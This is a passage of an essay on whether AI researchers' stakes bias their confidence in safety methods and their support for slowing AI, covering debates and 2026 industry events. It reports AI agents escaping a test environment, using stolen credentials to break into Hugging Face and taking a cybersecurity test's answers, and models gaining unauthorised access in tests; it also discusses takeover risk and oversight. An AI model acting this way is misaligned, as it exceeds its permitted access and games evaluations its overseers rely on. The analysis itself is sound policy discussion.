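Ngo thinks the field's way of reasoning made this easy. Researchers justified a project by comparing the future if it went ahead with the future if it didn't, and there are so many possible futures that an ambitious person can usually find a comparison that favours the job she wants.

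Ngo's best example is the "overhang" argument. If computer chips pile up faster than people learn to use them, a later breakthrough could put them all to use at once, and AI could improve dangerously fast. Some safety researchers concluded that it was better to make progress early and use up the spare capacity. Ngo objects that people applied the same argument to algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later.

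One of his readers defended a better version of the argument. In this version, early progress brings powerful AI sooner, but AI then improves more slowly at each level because fewer chips are available, so researchers get more months with systems that are almost dangerous. That may be true, but the argument works only if those extra months are worth more than the years lost earlier.

Ngo includes himself in the criticism. He says money and prestige were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He once voted against a forum post that criticised AI companies, apparently because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. In 2022 or 2023 he heard OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argue that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang of chips, and believed him. Altman later tried to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have made the overhang larger. Ngo now believes he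 had flinched from the possibility that Altman was insincere.

This is unusually direct testimony that a stake affected someone's judgement. But people who leave an institution and turn against it have reasons to remember their time there as worse than it was.

### The disputed parts of the history

Readers corrected several details in Ngo's account. Two recent books on the AI industry treat the field's safety arguments as having backfired, and one lists Paul Christiano among those who favoured aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Ngo had also written that Dario Amodei, who led that work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, was unwilling to hold back even a paper showing how predictably models improve with size. He withdrew the claim after readers gave him evidence that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months. A researcher formerly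 on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team said he had told colleagues at the time that the safety case for WebGPT was poor. Safety researchers were therefore not all persuaded by the same arguments, even within OpenAI.

Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising very capable AI, gave the most detailed reply. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that if those choices had made things worse, he should change his own policy. But he also wanted the benefits counted. Today's models mostly refrain from causing havoc, write out much of their reasoning in words people can read, and are useful for investigating other models. Marks thinks safety research probably deserves some of the credit.

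Ngo answered that nobody can reliably estimate what would have happened otherwise. That is fair, but it also means he cannot show that the research did more harm than good, as he acknowledges. His evidence of bias is that so many of the arguments recommended well-paid and prestigious work. This is suggestive, but some people did not follow those incentives. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to do theoretical research and later worked in government, and MIRI kept much of its research secret in case it made AI more capable.

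Marks also gave an example of a company's interests affecting what its safety researchers publish. He publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work makes models more valuable, and to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who care more about staying ahead of competitors.

The study *Safetywashing* examines benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure progress, rather than researchers' motives. One of its authors told Ngo that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with a model's general ability. A team could improve its score on one of these by building a more capable model and sincerely report this as progress on safety.

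### Did training on human feedback speed up AI?

In defending his work, Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on people's judgements, because these are slow and expensive to collect. He wanted to show that it could work so that others would take an interest in its deeper flaws, such as a model learning to mislead the people who judge it. More ambitious proposals, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems, also needed this first step.

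Christiano estimated that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done the most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He thought the work might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also thought that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations, and that other companies would soon have adopted human feedback too.

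Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He thought human feedback had made ChatGPT possible as a product, and guessed that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found this absurd until they compared definitions. Habryka had in mind total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano then guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. The midpoints of their ranges differ by a factor of about five.

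Ngo complains more specifically that Christiano's defence does not mention a result from OpenAI's tests, in which people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of a 175-billion-parameter model. When a reader pressed him, Ngo admitted that the smaller model might have learned the tastes of those particular judges, which could reduce its advantage a good deal. He still thought Christiano should have discussed the result.

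Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and one of the sharpest critics of this kind of research, praised a follow-up paper on human feedback because it measured the point at which the method starts to break down. This surprised Ngo, who became slightly more inclined to think that the work had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. Praise from a critic is better evidence than Christiano's own opinion, although Yudkowsky was praising the measurement more than the method.

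Christiano has a stake here, since his reputation rests partly on this work and he is judging his own past decisions. He probably underestimates its effect somewhat, as people tend to favour their own choices. But he does not treat the method as a solution. He expects simple versions to run into difficulties and perhaps prove unworkable, and he says that progress on human feedback is not automatically progress on alignment. Dai's argument is about misjudging whether such work makes advanced AI safe. Any bias Christiano has seems instead to affect his view of how much harm the work did.

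### A researcher inside a company who thinks the problem is unsolved

Stakes do not make everyone at AI companies overconfident. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) for his colleagues before publishing a version for everyone. He considers current models pretty well aligned, but he thinks the hard part will come when people can no longer check what models do by reading their output.

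In early 2024 Hubinger had estimated the chances that three possible causes of misalignment would prove catastrophic:

- 5% to 10% for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text
- 10% to 15% for later training that accidentally brings out a malicious character
- 20% to 25% for training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, which rewards a model for gathering money and influence

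By late 2025 he had reduced the first to between 1% and 5%, because larger models had shown no sign of the problem. He did not reduce the third, which he thought nobody had yet really tested. If the causes were independent, his latest figures (and the 2024 ones where he gave no update) would imply a chance of between 29% and 39% that at least one proves catastrophic:

1 − (0.99 × 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.29
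1 − (0.95 × 0.85 × 0.75) ≈ 0.39

The causes probably overlap, so the combined figure should be somewhat lower. It is still much higher than the 15% given by Sevilla, who runs an outside organisation. Dickens puts the chance of a catastrophe at about two in three if companies follow their current plans. The three were answering slightly different questions, but Hubinger's salary does not seem to have made him less worried. He also changed his estimate in response to evidence, and only for the risk that the evidence concerned.

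The essay is weaker evidence about what Hubinger would conclude from this. A researcher can be realistic about how hard a problem is and still be too hopeful about their own way of solving it. Hubinger's remedies are research programmes, several of which Anthropic already pursues, and he supports a plan to have AI systems do most of the remaining alignment research. He warns that a race could leave too little time for that research, but he does not call for a slowdown in the essay.

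Outsiders may also hear a more confident message than researchers would give. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started in 2018, told Ngo that staff guided researchers to answer questions about human extinction by dismissing such talk as science-fiction alarmism, saying that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design", and steering the conversation towards benefits such as health. Relaxing this guidance took months of internal pressure. The former employee blamed middle managers who did not understand the issue, not the company's leaders. In this case, the public and officials could have been given false confidence even if no safety researcher was overconfident.

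### A mechanism that needs no bias

Dai has since proposed another way that good safety research could make a slowdown less likely. He thought of it while trying to work out why Carlsmith's move to Anthropic bothered him, even though he had long wanted more philosophers to work on alignment. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) divides safety problems into those that company leaders and officials can see and understand, and those that they cannot. Leaders will probably not release an AI system while a problem they can see remains unsolved, but they may well release one with a hidden problem because they see no reason to wait.

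Suppose the visible problems will take four years to solve and the hidden ones ten. Leaders release the system once the visible problems are solved, when the hidden ones are less than half solved. If talented people join the work on the visible problems and finish it in two years, leaders release the system two years earlier, leaving half as much time for the hidden problems. This happens even if everything the researchers report is true and nobody is overconfident about any method. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems may have little value or even do harm, and that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

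The argument depends on leaders waiting for visible problems to be solved, and one of Dai's readers doubted that they would. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". About a week later the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. If visible failures don't delay anyone, fixing them quickly doesn't reduce the time left to work on hidden problems. The argument is also weaker if hidden problems depend on visible ones. Dai acknowledges that Christiano could defend human feedback in this way, as practice for the harder task of supervising AI systems that people cannot understand.

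Another reader was more worried that fixing a visible problem can make a hidden one worse. Human feedback, for example, can train a model to stop doing things that look bad without stopping it from doing bad things that look fine. Christiano accepts that this can happen but replies that researchers can still train models without human feedback to study the underlying fault.

This mechanism and the one in Dai's original comment call for different remedies. Selling shares or hiring disinterested experts would correct a biased judgement, but would not help here, because the experts already give leaders accurate answers about the problems they can see. Somebody would have to show them the problems they are missing. Stakes probably contribute to both mechanisms. Companies pay people to work on problems that embarrass them or put customers off, and a researcher who studies obscure philosophical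 problems will find fewer jobs. Stakes would then affect which problems researchers work on, even if bias had little effect on how well they judge their results.

Both mechanisms also lead companies to release systems sooner than they otherwise would. A historian who sees a company release a system after a reassuring safety report therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the report was too optimistic, or whether it was accurate but the company's leaders set their safety requirements too low.

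### What people who want a pause could lose

Advocates of a pause have stakes as well, though most are not financial. Elmore's organisation exists to get a pause, and MIRI has made a halt its main goal. If alignment turned out to be easy, their leaders would lose standing and their donors might leave. These advocates therefore have some reason to discount good news about alignment, just as researchers at AI companies have reason to discount bad news.

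A campaigner who helps lead PauseAI in Germany told Ngo's readers in a comment that he had quit his job for the movement and had hardly any money. While writing the comment, he noticed that he was thinking about how it might win him admiration and donations. He had little to gain financially, but he had given up a career for the cause and might find it very hard to decide that the cause was mistaken.

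Ngo also benefits from criticising the field. One reader pointed out that his essays had brought him more respect than he probably had at OpenAI, and Kulveit noted that people listen to Ngo partly because he used to work there. Ngo agreed that his money and prestige from OpenAI should make people more sceptical of him. Dickens ended his post by listing reasons not to trust his own judgement, including his pessimism about the companies' plans and his willingness to delay benefits to people alive today for the sake of future generations.

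There is no reason to expect these opposing biases to cancel out. The companies have far more money than the campaigners and can hire many more experts. Advocates of a pause also get less feedback on their predictions. A company's researchers may eventually see a flawed training method fail, but if governments agree to a pause, nobody will find out whether the system they stopped would have been dangerous.

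## Did stakes stop people at AI companies from supporting a slowdown in 2026?

In 2026 the leading AI companies began discussing a slowdown with their staff, their rivals and the White House, which makes the year a test of Dai's argument. If professional stakes work as he fears, people with the most to lose should have been more confident than others in existing safety methods and less willing to back a slowdown.

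Founders, chief scientists and senior safety staff had the most to lose, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public. But a founder could lose money in a slowdown even if she had no opinion about alignment research, so a fair test has to cover both whether these people supported a slowdown and what they said about their safety methods.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise to pause

At the World Economic Forum in early 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would favour a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Soon afterwards, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop unilaterally.

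Since 2023 Anthropic had followed a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for dangerous models. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. Williams and Freund confirm in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also included a commitment to pause. This commitment was itself a proposed solution, because it let people support further development on the understanding that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards fell behind. One commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

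On 24 February Anthropic replaced the policy that contained its promise to pause. It did not mention the promise in its announcement, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped it. One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the revision. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had given unclear results, and more powerful models come out before such trials finish. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models on its own.

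Anthropic loosened its commitments even though it admitted how little its tests could show, so the change did not come from overconfidence in a safety method. If anyone had been overconfident, it was the people who had earlier assured others that a company would keep such commitments while its rivals pressed ahead.

### The breach and the July statement

In June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a way to pause development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors.

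On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment. The incident involved a newly released model and an internal research system. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the agents reached the internet through an unknown software flaw. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and took the answers to the cybersecurity test they had been given. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

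A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let people control how fast AI advances once AI systems are building their own successors. They feared that once AI systems did most AI research, progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wrote that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

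The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports 1,134 signatures on the first day. By the next day there were more than 1,200. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, as did Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording.

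The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from that evening, which uses LinkedIn to estimate how many people each company employs:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | about 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | about 10,200 |

Anthropic's staff signed the statement at about three times the rate of OpenAI's staff and five times the rate of Google DeepMind's. This counts against the simple claim that valuable shares made people unwilling to sign, since Anthropic's staff should then have been among the most reluctant. However, Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI. About 96% of the staff at the three companies did not sign, but many of them do no research, and some may never have seen the statement.

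The signatories also gave up very little by signing, since, as thezvi notes, they wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Their views varied a good deal. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who signed promised his followers that he would fight against pausing forever. We can therefore infer from a signature that someone wanted the option of slowing down, but not that they would vote to use it.

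### OpenAI stops some of its training

A company that stops its own training gives up progress that its rivals can still make. On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow work on a new model, Astra, until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

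On 18 August OpenAI announced that after the Hugging Face breach it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and used the time to strengthen security and monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, was still on hold. According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. It released Astra within five weeks of announcing the delay.

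The new safeguards increased the computing needed for parts of training by about 20%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI could do about 17% less of that training (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83). This loss is real but small compared with the decades of delay that Dai has in mind.

OpenAI's motives were mixed. Its safety framework required it to act if a model might pose a critical risk, and it had just suffered an embarrassing public breach. Several senior safety staff had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left without a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*).

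If Freedman is right, professional identity pushed OpenAI towards caution. People who join a company to make AI safe have a stake in believing that the company behaves responsibly, and they can threaten to leave when it doesn't. But they can carry out that threat only once. After the most worried people have left, those who remain will be more confident on average, even if nobody has changed their mind.

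Anthropic, by contrast, had said four days before OpenAI's announcement that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Of everything the companies said in 2026, this comes closest to what Dai predicted, because a company with a stake in its safety methods cited them as a reason not to stop. Its argument may still have been sound, since OpenAI's failure to contain its agents did not prove that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. But Anthropic's own models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, after someone accidentally gave them an internet connection.

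### September: the researchers doubt, and Washington refuses

In early September Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had called alignment an unsolved problem the year before, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports all three statements.

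Hubinger and Coxon were discussing future systems, so they did not directly contradict Anthropic's August report on safeguards for its current ones. But it is hard to call Pachocki or Hubinger overconfident. Both had senior jobs at companies about to list their shares, and both said publicly that the main problem remained unsolved.

The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China was calling the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic".

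Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with other companies, according to a Bloomberg report that Siddiqui (2026) relays in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A few days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He said he had been convinced by the Hugging Face breach and the speed at which AI was helping to build new AI. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. The slowdown itself would require other companies to join, and eventually other countries.

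Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A rule that slowed every company equally would help the leader stay ahead, and Amodei argued that companies could coordinate their pacing without losing their commercial advantage. A large shareholding in Anthropic is therefore not a clear reason to oppose this kind of slowdown, and could be a reason to support it. This makes the July signatures and Amodei's essay weaker evidence against Dai, because the people who signed and Amodei may not have been acting against their own interests.

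### Proposals to limit the pace

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require audits and set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. But Amodei still thought that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed that people can build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to think otherwise, he wrote, it would stop. Hubinger, one of his senior researchers, had been less sure in September.

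On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They also revealed that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after another agent escaped.

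Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. Pachocki had proposed perplexity the week before. They also wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

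### Were company researchers more confident than outsiders?

Surveys could test the claim more directly than public statements, which company lawyers and press officers may have edited. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before the events described above. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and the rest worked elsewhere. Only about 14% of the 182 people invited agreed to talk.

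Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Company researchers took the prospect more seriously than academics did. All of those still at the companies said they regularly discussed it at work, while one PhD student said that raising it at a university could make you look like a crackpot.

This looks like the opposite of what a simple theory of stakes predicts. However, a researcher who expects AI to become enormously powerful is also saying that his company may become enormously valuable. Some participants thought this gave the companies a reason to exaggerate, and others noted that firm believers tend to leave universities for the companies. Someone who believes AI will be powerful can also have too much faith in the methods for controlling it.

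Field and colleagues asked about red lines, meaning limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured measures to make AI development more transparent. One company researcher feared that a fixed limit could ban harmless progress, and another thought checking compliance would be a nightmare. These worries are reasonable, although people who stand to lose from a limit have an extra reason to notice its flaws.

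A 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts to rate their agreement with various statements from 1 to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for engineers. Safety researchers were therefore by far the most worried group. They have a stake in the danger as well as in its solutions, since their jobs would matter less if AI turned out to be harmless.

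Neither study measured support for a slowdown or confidence in particular safety methods. To test Dai's claim, a survey would have to ask safety staff and equally knowledgeable outsiders how likely a specific method is to work and how long a slowdown they would accept. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on which methods they find most promising. If researchers also recorded who worked on each method, they could check whether people rate their own method more highly than others do.

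### Why there was still no binding slowdown

Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might both prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Even perfectly unbiased safety researchers at both companies would not change this unless someone could bind both sides. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might also break competition law, which is one reason Amodei wanted government support.

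The government had its own reasons to refuse. Bessent worried about China and did not argue that existing safety methods were good enough. He spoke the same week that senior people at the companies announced their doubts, so experts' overconfidence can hardly explain his answer. The administration did take smaller steps. That autumn it set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and, in a voluntary accord with the companies, encouraged something like Amodei's outside evaluators.

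Company money may have influenced policy in less visible ways. The New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to work against the companies' public positions, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. If he is right, a commercial stake helped to block precautions, but this is the familiar problem of corporate lobbying, which can occur without any researcher misjudging a safety method.

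The timing also limits what we can learn from 2026. The companies' leaders moved furthest toward supporting a slowdown after a public failure of the methods meant to contain their models. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict this, since the breach made it harder to make a reasonable case that existing containment was good enough. The breach did much less to weaken confidence in solutions to problems that have not yet caused a visible accident, including most of the problems in Dai's original comment.

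Stakes may have influenced the kind of slowdown people supported more than whether they supported one. Amodei thought even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He said calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because models then were too weak to learn much from. Dai thinks some of the problems need decades. Company researchers would also lose much less from a year or two of alignment research than from a pause of decades.

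MIRI's Nate Soares made a related criticism of the July statement. He thought that asking for time to "develop security measures, and strengthen oversight" made the danger look manageable with ordinary techniques. thezvi replied that such measures could be necessary without being sufficient, and that the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. If so, many employees were willing to ask for more time to work on their solutions but not to say that the work itself might have to stop. We would expect this if Dai's argument is right, but also if the employees had honestly concluded that a year or two was enough.

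Altman and Brockman's plan would make such judgements much more important. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, so somebody would have to decide when a method has improved enough. The companies' own safety researchers know most about the methods and would probably supply much of the evidence. If these researchers overestimated their own work, companies could pass a limit too soon without breaking any rules.

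## How much would be lost if agreement on a slowdown came late?

If overconfident experts delay or shorten a slowdown, the harm depends on how useful the lost time would have been and on whether governments would otherwise have agreed to slow down. MacAskill and Dai both favour slowing AI, but in the comments under MacAskill's essay they disagreed about how much more a long slowdown would help than a short one.

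### The case for short slowdowns

MacAskill is discussing an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software. He thinks the value of lengthening it grows at most logarithmically, so each doubling of its length adds no more value than the one before. Extending it from six months to a year would then be worth at least as much as extending it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier. If the growth is exactly logarithmic, extending the explosion from six months to two years (two doublings) gives 38% of the benefit of extending it to twenty years (5.3 doublings), with about 8% of the extra time.

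He suspects the real curve flattens even sooner, because nobody can do better than solve a problem completely and because even a short delay gives people time to notice what is happening. MacAskill (2026) proposed in *Idea* that the United States pause frontier development for just one month once AI passes an agreed threshold, and use the month to hold an international convention.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained why a field's progress might follow a logarithm. If its problems take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years of work, solving the first four takes 15 years and the fifth takes 16 more, so each solution requires roughly doubling the total effort. The pattern holds if difficulties vary widely, harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones, and no single discovery dwarfs the rest. It can break down early in a field, and research on AI welfare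 and machine persuasion is now roughly at that stage.

A similar argument applies to a single problem. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* recommends that someone with no idea how hard a problem is should estimate its difficulty from how much effort has already failed to solve it. Each doubling of total effort then has the same chance of success. This supports MacAskill's curve, but philosophers have worked on consciousness for centuries, so six more months of work is far less than a doubling.

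MacAskill answers that AI systems could do much of the work if companies train them for it and leaders listen to the results. Dai replied that people can currently assess progress on these problems only by their own judgement, and that it may be easier for an AI system to impress them than to make real progress. But he also thought AI might speed up philosophy much more than science, since philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. If he is right about that, and people can learn to check the results, a short pause could achieve more than his comparison with the slow history of metaethics suggests.

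### Dai's reasons for wanting longer

Dai answered that his worry about overconfidence does not depend on the shape of the curve. That seems right, because if a slowdown of any length is worth having, making one harder to agree on does some harm. The shape affects only the amount of harm. Dai also gave three reasons why long pauses might be worth more than a logarithm implies.

If scientists learned to enhance human intelligence, each generation of enhanced people could speed up research on these problems as it grew up. Almost none of this benefit would come early, which favours long pauses. Carlsmith, the philosopher who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, estimates that enhancing biological brains and then waiting for the enhanced people to do the research would take more than a decade. Copying human brains into computers could be faster once the technology existed, but he cites an estimate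 that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

Humanity might also make enough progress to reach a threshold of good judgement, where people would see that they should hold AI back until the risk was acceptable, and would manage to do it. The last bit of progress before that threshold would be enormously valuable, but nobody knows where the threshold lies. If it is equally likely to fall within any doubling of the time available, the expected value of extra time again follows MacAskill's logarithm.

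Dai's remaining reason is that a near-optimal future may require people to solve several problems and get all of them right. He illustrated this with a formula.

### Four problems that must all be solved

Let x be the length of a pause in years, and suppose that the chance of solving one problem is

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

The chance of failure starts at one half and halves every ten years. If there are four independent problems like this, the chance of solving all of them is f(x)⁴, where f(x) is the chance of solving one.

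| Length of pause | One problem | Gain over the decade | All four problems | Gain over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | | 0.06 | |
| 10 years | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 20 years | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 30 years | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.19 |

If there is one problem to solve, each decade adds half as much as the one before. If there are four, the second decade adds slightly more than the first, because solving one problem is worth little while the others remain unsolved.

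The result depends heavily on the four problems being independent. If they could only be solved together, perhaps because one philosophical breakthrough would settle them all, the chance of solving all four would be the same as for one, and the second decade would add half as much as the first. Giving equal weight to this case and the independent one yields chances of 0.28, 0.53 and 0.73 at 0, 10 and 20 years, so even moderate overlap makes the second decade less valuable than the first. The same is true with three independent problems instead of four. The example also assumes that solving three problems out of four is worth nothing. In Cotton-Barratt's model the benefits of separate solutions add up, and someone who thinks a future with three problems solved would still be quite good should prefer his curve.

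However, the time scale Dai chose matters more than the number of problems. With his figures, going from six months to a year raises the chance of solving all four problems by only about one percentage point, while going from ten years to twenty raises it by 27. If the chance of failure halved every year instead, going from six months to a year would add 14 points, and going from ten years to twenty would add about 0.2. The two men therefore disagree less about mathematics than about how hard the problems are. Researchers' confidence in their own solutions affects this judgment, because anyone who thinks a solution is nearly finished will see little use for a second decade.

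### "No long pause is coming"

The LessWrong reader who told Dai that no useful pause is coming says he has thought so since the early 1990s. He expects a minor slowdown at most, even if every expert agreed that a long pause was needed. The American government's refusals in 2026 fit this view.

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* gives a more detailed version of the objection. In it, a supporter of a pause describes a conversation with antra, a contributor to Anima Labs, who doubted that anyone could regulate the training of new AI systems for more than three or four years before somebody defected. A country could use a secret AI system every day, whereas it gets little from a nuclear weapon that nobody knows about. The conversation was informal, but it left the supporter more wary of a pause.

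Carlsmith's figures point to a similar limit. He cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a leading developer paused, a secret project with 10% of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half:

log₂(10) × 8 months ≈ 27 months
log₂(100) × 8 months ≈ 53 months

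The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 5 to 14 months for each halving. A pause would probably also slow research on algorithms, because researchers need computing power for experiments, but AI systems that do their own research could speed it up. A limit of a few years is too short if the problems need decades of work, but it allows the slowdowns that MacAskill considers most valuable.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040 Plan A*, which proposes a longer slowdown to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan's main element as a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the planners think inspectors could check compliance because about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres.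 They estimate a 5% to 20% chance that something like their plan will happen, and Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% risk of catastrophe even if it does.

Matthew Barnett opposes long AI pauses but thinks they could happen, and he fears one that never ends. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he notes that some moratoriums, such as the one on recombinant DNA, ended quickly, while others became permanent bans.

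The loss can matter even if agreement is unlikely. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no effort. Part of that gap comes from effort rather than time. But if an agreement would reduce the risk of everyone dying by 20 percentage points, and overconfident experts lowered its chance from 10% to 9%, the risk would rise by 0.2 percentage points (0.01 × 0.20), or an expected 16 million deaths in a world of eight billion people. The LessWrong reader's objection makes Dai's worry unimportant only if the chance of agreement is very close to zero.

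Expecting failure can also help cause it. Carlsmith doubts that the race has to be a prisoner's dilemma, because each side's best choice may depend on what it expects the other to do. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and few governments would think victory worth that.

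Overconfidence could undermine this. If advisers persuade a government that its own safety methods reduce the 50% to 12%, rushing will seem to add only two percentage points, and the government may race even when its rival is holding back.

### Could a pause do harm?

Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. Researchers make complex systems safe by testing them and fixing what goes wrong. A pause would have limited them to testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. She thought they could already align such models pretty well. She compared this to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study. They mostly did theory and, in her view, achieved very little.

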